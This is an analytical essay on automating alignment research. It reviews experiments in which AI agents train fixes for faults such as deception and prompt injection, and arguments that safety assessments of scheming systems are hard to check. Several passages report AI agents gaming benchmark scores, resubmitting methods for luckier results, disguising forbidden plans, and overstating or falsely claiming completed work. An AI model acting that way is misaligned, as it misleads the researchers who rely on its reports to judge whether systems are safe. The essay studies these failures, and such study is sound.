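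The agents also gamed the score. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On a programming task, the strong model was supposed to predict whether some code was correct, but an agent found it could run the code and read off the answer. These tricks raised the score but provided no evidence about how a weak model can teach a strong one. Anthropic detected and disqualified them, but concluded that people would have to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

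Besides choosing the problem and the score, people influenced the search only by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that look inside models. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the people. Giving the agents a detailed workflow made them do much worse. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them.

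### Ten faults in August 2026

Chen and colleagues took this further by having agents correct faults in AI models. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), revealing private information, and complying with jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past safety training). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel and could read one another's results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the models they trained were small and publicly available.

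For each fault, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. The measure of success on each benchmark was again the share of a gap:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

In the shop study, the model was honest in 82 per cent of the conversations with a sales target. Training that raised this to 91 per cent would close half the gap to 100 per cent, since (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

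Chen and colleagues combined the shares using a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the three shares multiplied together. This penalises uneven improvement. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. If one benchmark fails to improve, the combined score is zero.

Several precautions made the score harder to game. The agents knew which benchmarks counted but could not see the questions. Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden from the agents to test whether methods worked beyond the benchmarks the agents had optimised for. A monitoring model read the code for each method before training and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. A method also failed, whatever its score, if it made the trained model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

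The best methods closed between 26 per cent of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96 per cent, for reward hacking. Reward hacking means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For deception, the best method closed 82 per cent. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always reduced the fault in audits.

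Another experiment came closer to the work of an AI company. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early, partly trained version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65 per cent in audits covering the ten faults. The released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. This is impressive for so little human work, but both scores came from AI auditors, which tested for no other faults.

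### Whose ideas were better

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who covered seven of the ten faults. The researchers averaged two and a half years in AI safety, and each had published on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method in detail. Chen and colleagues then carried out each method and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

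The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents overtook that idea after 6.4 hours on average. But for three faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and improved every benchmark, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, they took 8.6 hours on average.

The comparison was unequal in two ways. The agents repeatedly scored and improved their methods for up to 48 hours, while the researchers could not see how their idea scored and then revise it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods per fault, against about four human ideas. If luck affects the scores, the highest of 150 probably includes a good deal of it. For example, if 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the top one would typically score about 8 points too high. Luck on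 the scored benchmarks cannot explain why the methods also did well on the hidden benchmark and in audits, but it makes their margin over the human ideas unreliable.

Chen and colleagues say that this was not a direct comparison. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have done better than the people recruited for the study. But the result shows that an agent team can search through far more methods than people can, and at a low price. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers that did the training, while the researchers were paid $150.

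The other test of human ideas avoids these problems. In 30 new runs, the agents had to start from a researcher's idea, and in 30 others they chose their own direction. Both groups could try as many methods as they liked within the same limits, and they did about equally well. Giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't help either. In an experiment on jailbreaks, the different ideas made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared after about 20 methods.

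The agents still relied on human research. They all began with a survey of published work, so Chen and colleagues caution that their test cannot show whether human ideas help in general. In one pair of runs on sycophancy, agents closed 29.4 per cent of the gap when given the survey and 20.7 per cent without it, though a single pair of runs is weak evidence. Of the methods agents proposed for sycophancy, 98 per cent built on the same published approach. For deception, the best agent method and the best human idea both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The agents automated choosing, combining and adapting known ideas, which also makes up a good deal of human research.

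### What the benchmarks left to people

Chen and colleagues revised the claims in the August version of their paper. They changed the title from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. In the later version, they also called the human ideas "one-shot" and added "largely" to the claim that the training preserved the models' general abilities.

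The last change was needed. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced the study on 28 August, described the fixes as not degrading capabilities. But an appendix in the blog version reports that instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. These methods passed the check because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops could be due to chance, but drops for all ten faults suggest that the fixes do make models worse at following instructions.

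Chen and colleagues also revised their account of who decides whether a fix works. In August, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" did. In the later version, benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance decide this, rather than open-ended human judgment. This is more accurate, because people had used their judgment to choose the benchmarks, reading about 25 of a benchmark's questions and 25 of a model's answers before accepting it.

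Their choice made a large difference. In one experiment, the agents had only one benchmark for prompt injection, a fault in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. They closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, the trained model closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and minus 11.9 per cent on the other, where it did worse than before training. The first result alone would have made the fault look mostly solved.

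Agents also did much of the checking. Claude models looked for cheating in the records of 1,601 attempts and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, an agent submitted the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. In others, an agent imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues reported none of the methods from these attempts. But the 2.4 per cent includes only cheating that the models recognised, and the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

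### The current division, task by task

The shop study's eight tasks show how work was divided between people and AI agents at the end of 2026. The table combines accounts from two companies, so it does not describe any single team.

| Task | Who mostly does it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the question | People | OpenAI, September |
| 2. Design the test | People choose or build it, and agents can invent scenarios | Chen and colleagues |
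| 3. Write the code | Agents, except for some difficult engineering | Anthropic, June; Udinmwen, November |
| 4. Run it | Agents | *Alignment is not solved*, January; Udinmwen, November |
| 5. Read the transcripts | Agents read most of them | *Alignment is not solved*, January |
| 6. Analyse the numbers | Agents, when people have fixed the measure | Anthropic, April |
| 7. Judge what the result shows about real use | People, perhaps with advice from agents | Anthropic, June |
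| 8. Decide whether to rely on it | People | OpenAI, September |

Several sources agree about the code, but the row on transcripts depends on one sentence Leike wrote eleven months ago. He wrote that Claude did "most" of the reading, but didn't give a percentage or say which transcripts people still read. A researcher who reads a random tenth of the transcripts may still learn a good deal about the model, but will learn less about its ordinary behaviour by reading only those an agent has marked as suspicious.

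The eight tasks don't include coming up with a remedy, because the shop study only measures lying. If the company decides not to release the model and looks for a way to train it to be honest, someone has to think of methods, try them and decide what to try next. In 2023, Leike counted that last task among those that ordinary progress in AI would not automate without a deliberate effort. Agents can now do it for deception and nine other faults, at least on small models, and people can hand over the search once they have good benchmarks.

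In both experiments, people chose the problem, decided how to measure success and interpreted the outcome. In the shop study, they would still have to decide whether flattery counts as deception, whether the 400 conversations resemble real ones, and whether a better score makes the model safe enough to release. Benchmarks exist for faults researchers already know about. Agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is new or rare, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, or when people disagree about what a good result is.

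### Design or drift

Anthropic and OpenAI have set out to automate a large part of research. In 2023 Leike aimed to automate at least 99 per cent of the tasks in alignment research. OpenAI aims to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a more independent automated researcher by March 2028. Africa heard that Anthropic wanted all its employees to have AI do as much of their job as possible, find out where it failed, and report the failures to the teams that train the models. If this second-hand account is right, Anthropic follows the leftover principle and is also trying to reduce the work left to people.

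The job left to people looks less deliberate. Anthropic expects that when Claude's code is as good as its engineers' code, people will stop writing code and only review it, and that their reviewing may then slow the rest of the work. It presents this as a consequence of better models, not as a job designed for people to do well. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose the benchmarks and refine the best methods, but they also based this division of labour on what the agents had done well. Their experiments did not test whether people could improve on the agents' best methods.

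Both companies depart from the leftover principle in some respects. OpenAI keeps decisions about scaling and releasing systems for people, and has not indicated that it would hand them over once an agent could make them cheaply. It also sees reasons to limit automation. According to Fortune (2026), the company admitted that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself while remaining aligned. Chen and colleagues chose faults that have benchmarks partly because automating this work seemed comparatively safe, whereas people judging the results without benchmarks might miss an agent's mistakes.

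So the companies seem to have chosen how far to automate and reserved a few decisions for people, while the rest of the human role depends on what agents cannot yet do. Complementary allocation would also require them to ask which of the automated tasks researchers need to keep doing. Leike does not raise this question in his January essay. He expects that people can follow the work of an automated researcher about as capable as they are, because alignment research is "our domain of expertise after all". His expectation depends on researchers keeping their expertise while agents write the code and read most of the transcripts.

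## Why the remaining judgments are hard to make and hard to check

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, argue that the judgments people still make in alignment research may also be the ones where mistakes are hardest to notice. They think that even AI agents with no intent to sabotage the research, working with careful people, could produce a convincing case that a dangerous system is safe.

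They picture AI development as a series of systems, with each generation of agents helping people study how to align the next. The work on each new system ends in an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that the system is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment may be a long formal document or one person's opinion. If the estimated risk is low enough, the company deploys the system, which then helps to assess its successor. A mistake in one assessment can therefore affect every later one.

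The estimate has to be calibrated as well as reassuring, so about one in a hundred systems with an estimated 1 per cent risk should be scheming. To tell a true rate of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent, someone would need nearly 300 systems whose aims later became known. No company releases anywhere near that many, so nobody can check an assessor's record as they would a weather forecaster's.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

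A crisp task has clear success criteria that experts agree on. In the shop study, calculating the margin of error is crisp because anyone who knows the formula can confirm that the answer is about 6 percentage points.

A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the result. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can reliably tell whether a computer has correctly labelled a bus in a photograph, though few could define exactly what makes a shape a bus. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) gave the example of deciding which of two chatbot replies is less offensive. At the time, companies could pay people to answer such questions, but Leike expected that to stop working as the tasks got harder.

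A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgment of the result is systematically flawed. Deciding what the model's 18 per cent rate of lying shows about real shops is probably such a task. Adding reviewers reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of mistakes the reviewers share. If five people are each independently right 70 per cent of the time, their majority verdict is right 84 per cent of the time. But if all five overlook the same thing, so does the majority, and an agent trained on their verdicts learns to overlook it too.

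Research on making AI more capable has fewer tasks of this kind. A developer who wants a model to solve more programming problems can count the problems it solves, but alignment researchers cannot safely count how often a model does serious harm.

### What a measurement shows about the real property

Bowkis and colleagues stress two judgments and briefly add a third. The first is how much researchers can learn about the property they care about from a proxy, meaning something they can measure. Proxies for alignment include honesty tests, signals from inside a model, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault so they can study it.

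Suppose researchers build a small model that schemes, and find a training method that stops it. To use this result in a safety assessment, someone has to judge how closely a fault planted in a small model resembles one that might arise by itself in a large one. Repeating the experiment would make the result more precise but wouldn't answer that question. In 2026, the agents that nearly solved prompt injection on one benchmark made almost no progress on two others, so the good score alone would have been very misleading. Researchers could see this because they had the other two benchmarks. For scheming in a system more capable than any before it, they may have no better test to compare with.

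### Ten reassuring studies

The second judgment is how to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. An invented example shows how much this can matter.

A company starts by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model is scheming. Researchers then carry out ten studies, and all ten are reassuring. Each study was certain to be reassuring if the model is not scheming and had a one in two chance of being reassuring if it is. If the studies are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The remaining probability of scheming is

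0.2 × (1/2)¹⁰ / (0.2 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 0.0002,

or about 0.02 per cent.

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on one assumption, such as a particular theory of how training shapes a model's character. There is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is false, and if it is, the studies come out reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. A scheming model then passes all ten with probability

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.101,

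and the remaining probability of scheming is

0.2 × 0.101 / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 0.025.

That is about 2.5 per cent, a hundred times more than before. A company that releases models only when the risk is below 1 per cent would release this one after the first calculation but not after the second, even though both use the same ten results.

Further studies of the same kind would hardly reduce the risk, which would still be 2.4 per cent after a hundred of them. Testing the assumption that the theory is true would be more useful. If that work cut the chance that the theory is false from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the risk would fall to about 0.3 per cent. But somebody has to guess the initial 10 per cent, and the result depends heavily on that guess. If it were 30 per cent instead, the risk would be 7 per cent.

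Studies can share weaknesses because the same agents produced them, the same people reviewed them, or they use the same methods. There is some evidence that AI models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar errors, after adjusting for accuracy, and that harder questions explained little of the trend. Both results come from questions with known answers, so they only suggest that agents would make similar mistakes in research.

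Safety engineers sometimes draw a network of which claims depend on which, and use it to calculate the overall risk. The network covers the dependencies they know about. An assessor could also reduce the number of dependencies to consider by asking an agent to pick a few key studies, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

### Steering a body of research

Bowkis and colleagues add the judgment of how to steer research, namely which directions deserve people and computers and whether the whole body of work is broad enough. The ten studies show why breadth matters. If five relied on one assumption and five on another, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being false, the remaining risk would be about 0.4 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent. But to divide the studies this way, someone would have had to notice the shared assumption before the money was spent.

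Experts seem to find even a simple version of this judgment difficult. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave 25 specialists descriptions of paired research ideas and asked them to predict which idea in each pair had done better on benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority verdict was right 48.9 per cent of the time, which is about chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for searching the literature was right 64.4 per cent of the time.

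That difference is only seven pairs, which could be luck. The specialists also spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction, much less than a researcher would spend choosing a project. The trained system's 77 per cent on a larger set of 1,585 pairs is better evidence that a model can learn this skill. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got a similar score, 77.1 per cent, from a far smaller model. GPT-5, without the special training, scored 61.1 per cent on the same test.

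Part of what researchers call taste can therefore be trained, and people may not be very good at it. But in both experiments, benchmark results had already shown which idea was better, and no benchmark measures whether a field relies too much on one assumption.

### From doing the research to reviewing it

People's share of these judgments changes as automation proceeds. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents improve scores on measures of alignment, create test situations and watch models for bad behaviour. People choose the measures and the main directions, judge how far the results apply beyond the experiments, and put together the safety assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI divided the work in a similar way in 2026.

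In the later stage, agents also invent the measures and the research programmes, and they increasingly write the safety assessments. These assessments may at first resemble the ones people write, then gradually use more unfamiliar concepts. People evaluate the finished work, set the general direction and allocate resources, much like a funding body reviewing the results of its grants.

So automation leaves people with the hardest judgments only in the early stage. Later, agents make most of them, and people decide whether to accept those judgments. This can still be hard, because a researcher reviewing an agent's safety assessment may lack two advantages that a funding body has. A funding body can usually rely on other scientists to repeat the work, or on its practical results, to expose a bad study, and it knows a good deal about the people it funds.

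### Why agents' mistakes may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents' mistakes in alignment research will be harder to find than people's, partly because developers train agents on human approval. For example, if an agent's work contains 50 obvious mistakes and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, they catch 50 in all. If training then teaches the agent to avoid the mistakes they caught, its next batch of similar work contains 5 obvious mistakes and 45 subtle ones. At the same rates, reviewers catch only 9 of these 50.

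In this example, training still helps, since 41 mistakes get through instead of 50. But review now catches only 18 per cent of mistakes, down from half, and a reviewer who remembers the old rate will take a clean report as stronger evidence than it is. The number that get through could also rise if training rewards an agent for making weak work look convincing.

Existing models show signs of this. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, described AI systems that oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they had not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. In tests reported the same month, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29 per cent of samples. The testers could detect this behaviour because they knew that the tasks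 were impossible.

An agent may also make mistakes that a person would not. For example, an agent writing a test for scheming might save it in a file called "scheming_test", where the model under test could see the name. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to check for it, though one who did could fix the name in seconds. Arguments that rely on concepts people cannot follow would be a more serious problem, because reviewers could not check them even with more time and care. Such arguments are also more speculative, and nothing in the 2026 experiments required them.

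Agents can also produce much more research than people, which pressures reviewers to read faster and gives an assessor more possible dependencies to consider. If agents invent a flawed measure of alignment, every later study aimed at improving the score will have the same flaw.

### Why trial and error may not correct them

Science often recovers from bad judgment because later work exposes it. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 led them to give up the idea. The mistake wasted effort but did little other harm. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

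In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin, also of the AI Security Institute, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a drug in a dish is safe but may reveal little about how it affects patients, and testing it on patients to find out may kill them. Someone training an AI system to make money can move gradually from safe to direct feedback by giving it a pretend trading account, then a real one, and finally letting it try to raise the value of a company. The worst likely result of each step is a financial or legal loss. Griffin thinks alignment research may have no comparable series of steps, since the last one would be to release a superhuman system and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

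A reader of Griffin's note replied that AI has improved quickly but continuously, with only small gaps in capability between one model and the next. If so, developers may see a problem while it is still mild. This is a good reply for faults that users can notice, such as a model lying to shoppers, because the company will receive complaints and can retrain the model. It is less reassuring about scheming, because a model that successfully hides its aims produces no complaints, even if it is only slightly more capable than its predecessor. Griffin himself treats whether progress is continuous as one of the questions the argument depends on.

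Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Their argument is therefore mainly about later systems. Nobody has yet seen an automated research programme fail the way they describe.

### Making alignment measurable

Leike responds that much of alignment research does not need hard-to-supervise judgment, because researchers can find ways to measure progress. In *Alignment is not solved*, he cites the performance-gap score, the audits by AI agents, and automated attacks, which measure how well safeguards hold against a model trying to get round them. In other areas, researchers could write criteria for good work, let agents optimise against them, and revise the criteria whenever the agents found a way to cheat.

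Experiments can also help answer some questions about what a proxy shows. Anthropic's researchers worried that Claude Opus 4.5 might behave well in audits because it recognised them as tests. They found a set of training data that caused much of this awareness and removed it. The finished model was much less aware of being tested and also much less misaligned. Leike concluded from this result, and from methods that look inside the model, that test awareness played a fairly minor part in the improvement the company had measured.

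This works when someone has thought of the possible flaw and can vary it. Leike acknowledges that once people no longer understand what models are doing, the work will feel like improving a score on a test they cannot inspect and do not fully trust. He also reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team spent much of 2025 on them.

For taste, he suggests training models on examples of good research decisions, as an alternative to having them try many ideas and repeat the best experiments. The forecasting studies support such training where results can be measured. Repeating an experiment makes a lucky result less likely to mislead, but it doesn't expose a false assumption that every run shares, such as the assumption that a test for scheming is valid.

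Leike argued in 2024 that people can also supervise work they could not have done themselves, because evaluating research is easier than producing it. Experiments he described from his time at OpenAI gave mixed support. People judged whether programs were correct slightly more accurately when an AI critic pointed out possible bugs, but the difference could have been due to chance. In another experiment, people had 45 seconds to check a model's solution to a school mathematics problem. When Leike and his colleagues trained the model only to get the right answer, people became worse at telling its correct solutions from its wrong ones. When they also trained it to convince a smaller checking model, people became better at telling them apart, but the model solved fewer problems than it could have. Developers can evidently make AI work easier to check, and it may become harder to check if they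 do not try.

### Using experiments to evaluate arguments

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research by how people evaluate it. For the easiest kind, they check whether a number has gone up. For what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret it and what it predicts, and they can settle many disagreements with more experiments or mathematics. For conceptual research, they have to rely mainly on thinking and arguing. Examples are philosophy and predicting the distant future, where the answer arrives too late to help.

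Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in the second group and is fairly optimistic that people can evaluate it, given their record in physics and biology. He is more worried about conceptual alignment research, such as identifying new threats or planning an overall strategy, because people have a poor record of settling such questions. Safety assessments are at least partly conceptual, since someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, and so is the argument that Bowkis and colleagues make about them.

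His main reply is that companies could automate empirical research first and use it to improve how people evaluate everything else. Agents could run large numbers of experiments on methods that help people judge work beyond their own expertise. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reach them. They could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI help lets people find them. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, as evidence of how it would do on problems people can't check.

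Bowkis and colleagues propose some similar experiments, so the disagreement is about how much such experiments could establish. In each experiment, somebody already knows the answer. To trust the same method on a safety assessment, people would have to judge that success on string theory carries over, which is another judgment about a proxy. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that existing methods can handle correlated evidence. Two AI systems debating a proof can narrow their disagreement to a single step for a person to check. A safety assessment may have no false step to find, because the mistake may be treating ten sound studies as independent when they are correlated.

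Carlsmith's plan could still help a good deal. In the invented example, experiments that tested the shared assumption cut the risk almost tenfold without anyone having to solve the general problem of combining evidence. The plan is weakest when nobody has noticed the assumption that needs testing.

### Judgment inside routine tasks

Even if agents do the crisp tasks and people keep the fuzzy ones, the crisp tasks still contain small judgment calls. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* argues that people cannot check them all. An agent's small errors may also all be in the same direction.

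People cannot make all of these judgments themselves, as the objection says, but most of them make little difference to the conclusion, and researchers can look for the ones that do. Suppose an agent made 40 yes-or-no choices in writing the marking program for the shop study, including whether to count evasive half-truths as lies. It could list the choices and rerun the analysis 40 times, reversing one each time. If 39 of the reversals barely change the result, but counting half-truths raises the rate of lying from 18 to 30 per cent, a person should decide whether to count them.

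This method misses choices that matter only in combination, and testing every combination of 40 choices would take about a trillion runs. It also misses any choice that the agent did not recognise as one. Still, it lets people keep the final judgments and take back the smaller ones that turn out to affect the conclusion, without having to check everything. But they will need to know enough about the study to see when the agent's list is incomplete.

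### In what sense these judgments are the hardest

Of the five senses of "hardest", "hard to check" fits best. All three judgments are hard to check because the true answer usually comes late, if at all. They are also hard for people to make, although the direct evidence comes mostly from brief predictions about benchmarks. Mistakes about what a proxy shows, or about how far studies depend on one another, could do extreme harm if they lead a company to release a dangerous system. Poor steering is less immediately dangerous. It mainly wastes time and money, but it can also leave an assessor with ten studies that share one weakness.

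It is less clear whether these judgments are hard for machines. Trained models can already predict which research idea will do better on a benchmark, and nobody has a reliable way to compare agents with people on the other judgments. Companies may keep these judgments for people because they cannot tell whether agents make them well, rather than because they know agents make them badly.

Only some of the judgments are rare. A company makes an overall safety assessment a few times a year, but researchers decide what a measurement shows in almost every study. They get plenty of practice at this but very little feedback on whether they were right.

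## Whether the argument about plant operators holds for alignment researchers

Bainbridge's account of plant operators suggests an argument about alignment research with five premises:

1. AI companies automate whatever research work they can.
2. The work that remains is ambiguous and hard.
3. Routine research work taught people to make the judgments that remain.
4. Nothing else will teach them.
5. AI development will still depend on people's judgments.

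If all five premises are true, AI development will depend on judgments that fewer and fewer people can make well. Anthropic and OpenAI have given agents most of the coding and many of the experiments, although they reserve some decisions for people. People still do the ambiguous, hard-to-check work, which is largely choosing questions and judging what results show. The more doubtful premises concern how people learn to judge and how long their judgment will be needed.

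### How researchers differ from operators

Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers but become less effective under time pressure. Alignment researchers seldom have to act within seconds. If the 18 per cent in the shop study looks odd, a researcher can reread the transcripts, run the test again or ask a colleague. A researcher who has not followed the study usually needs a few hours to catch up.

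Alignment researchers may not have time to examine results closely. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reports that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described development pushes that last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. A researcher in such a push may judge a result from the summary alone.

Researchers also lack an alarm that signals when to look more closely. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. An agent could hide problems in a similar way. Suppose 30 of the 400 conversations crash because the model refuses to answer, and the agent, instructed to deliver complete data, replaces them with 30 that work. The final table contains 400 conversations and no sign of the refusals. Someone running the program by hand would have seen the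 crashes.

A plant may run in much the same way for decades, but AI companies replace their models within months, so some of what a researcher learned from reading older models' transcripts will be out of date. This makes losing old experience matter less, but a researcher who stops reading transcripts also falls behind sooner.

Plant operators and alignment researchers differ most in the feedback they get. Operators who control a plant by hand often see the effects of their actions soon enough to correct mistakes within seconds, while a researcher may never learn whether a judgment was right. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes a 2006 neuroscience paper that helped establish a theory of what causes Alzheimer's disease. Scientists cited the paper thousands of times over nearly 20 years, although it contained clear evidence of fraud and the theory may be wrong.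 Those scientists did plenty of laboratory work in that time. Routine work may therefore have taught alignment researchers less about their hardest judgments than the argument requires.

### What staff at AI companies say about their skills

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). On average, respondents used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier. Some feared that their skills were fading as they delegated more.

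Several employees missed things they used to learn by accident. One said that tracking down a difficult bug by hand involves reading a lot of irrelevant code, which gives people a better idea of how the whole system works, while Claude takes them straight to the bug. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could then recall the details in conversation, but now had to ask AI. A third noted that people usually learn a task by solving an easy case before struggling with a harder one, and that Claude lets them skip the easy case.

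People need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it, which Anthropic calls a "paradox of supervision". One employee worried much more about losing the ability to supervise Claude than about being unable to work without it.

Others were less concerned. One said testing ideas faster had helped them learn, and another said they had lost only minor skills, such as making charts. A third was sure their engineering skills were declining but thought they could get them back if necessary. One engineer objected that worrying about getting rusty assumes programming will someday go back to how it was before AI. That is a reasonable point about writing code, but people may need the same skill to check code that Claude writes.

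Anthropic later reported similar cases in *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026, one employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that when everything broke, they realised they had "no idea what I've been up to anymore". The second employee had lost track of the work, but had not necessarily lost any skill.

In November 2026, Addy Osmani, an engineer on Anthropic's Claude Code team, wrote that "nothing in my day-to-day forces critical thinking on me now", according to TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'*. He finds it harder to stay alert as obvious mistakes become rarer. 凤凰网's report on his essay, *Anthropic工程师警告：AI智能体越强，人类越易陷入“认知投降”* (2026), gives his example of someone who reads an agent's first report carefully, skims the second and checks only the outline of the third.

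Employees have noticed their skills fading, failed to learn new ones, and lacked a clear picture of their own work. But nobody tested whether their skills had declined. The 2025 survey was not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to answer. Most of the comments are about programming, so they are weak evidence that anyone has become worse at judging what a safety study shows.

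### How much routine research taught people

Agreement among experienced researchers is one test of what experience has taught them. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them. Before discussing the proposals, pairs of researchers preferred the same one only 53 per cent of the time, where chance would give about 50 per cent.

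Low agreement limits how accurate the researchers can be. If each independently picks the better proposal with probability *p*, two of them agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². At 53 per cent agreement, each would be right about 62 per cent of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they are less accurate than that. But some of the proposals may have been about equally good, in which case disagreement is weak evidence about the researchers' accuracy.

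Specialists who predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks also did about as well as random guessing. Together, these results suggest that years of research teach people only a little about choosing between directions, at least when they choose from a short description.

Routine work probably teaches more about whether to trust a particular result, as reading the transcripts did in the shop study. Experience also seems to help people notice bad work from agents. For example, a security engineer at Anthropic rejected a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of thing a talented junior engineer might suggest.

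Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. This is evidence that expertise is still useful, but not that people acquired it through routine work. Experts may also give Claude different tasks.

Heads of scientific laboratories are an apparent counterexample. Many rarely run experiments, yet their colleagues trust them to interpret results. But most did laboratory work for years first, so their example suggests that judgment can last a long time without routine practice. This is more reassuring about today's senior alignment researchers than about newcomers. Heads of laboratories can also talk to the student who ran an experiment and hear about something odd that was not in the report. If agents ran every experiment, the head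 would depend on the agents to mention such things.

### Whether people could learn in other ways

Agents make experiments faster, so researchers might get more feedback. Suppose a study takes two weeks by hand and two days with agents. In a 48-week year, a researcher would see 120 results instead of 24, and would see each one while they still remembered why they had expected something else. An Anthropic engineer described a similar change in product work, where building, meeting and revising used to take a couple of weeks but could now fit into a working session of a couple of hours.

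This is a good objection when an experiment can settle the question. If a researcher suspects that near copies among the 400 conversations distorted the result, an agent can replace them and rerun the test the same day. But another hundred tests like it would not show how the model behaves in real shops. Researchers also have to think about the results to learn from them. In Anthropic's trial with unfamiliar Python code, people with an AI assistant learned less than those without one.

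People also learn judgment from colleagues, and AI may be weakening this kind of learning too. In the 2025 interviews, about half of the Anthropic staff said they worked with their teams much as before. Others talked to colleagues less, and one sent 80 to 90 per cent of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked for help less often, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. In 2026 another employee described small requests for help as a "gift economy" that had created mutual awareness. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’* that Fiona Fung, an engineering leader at the company, said some employees felt lonely using Claude Code.

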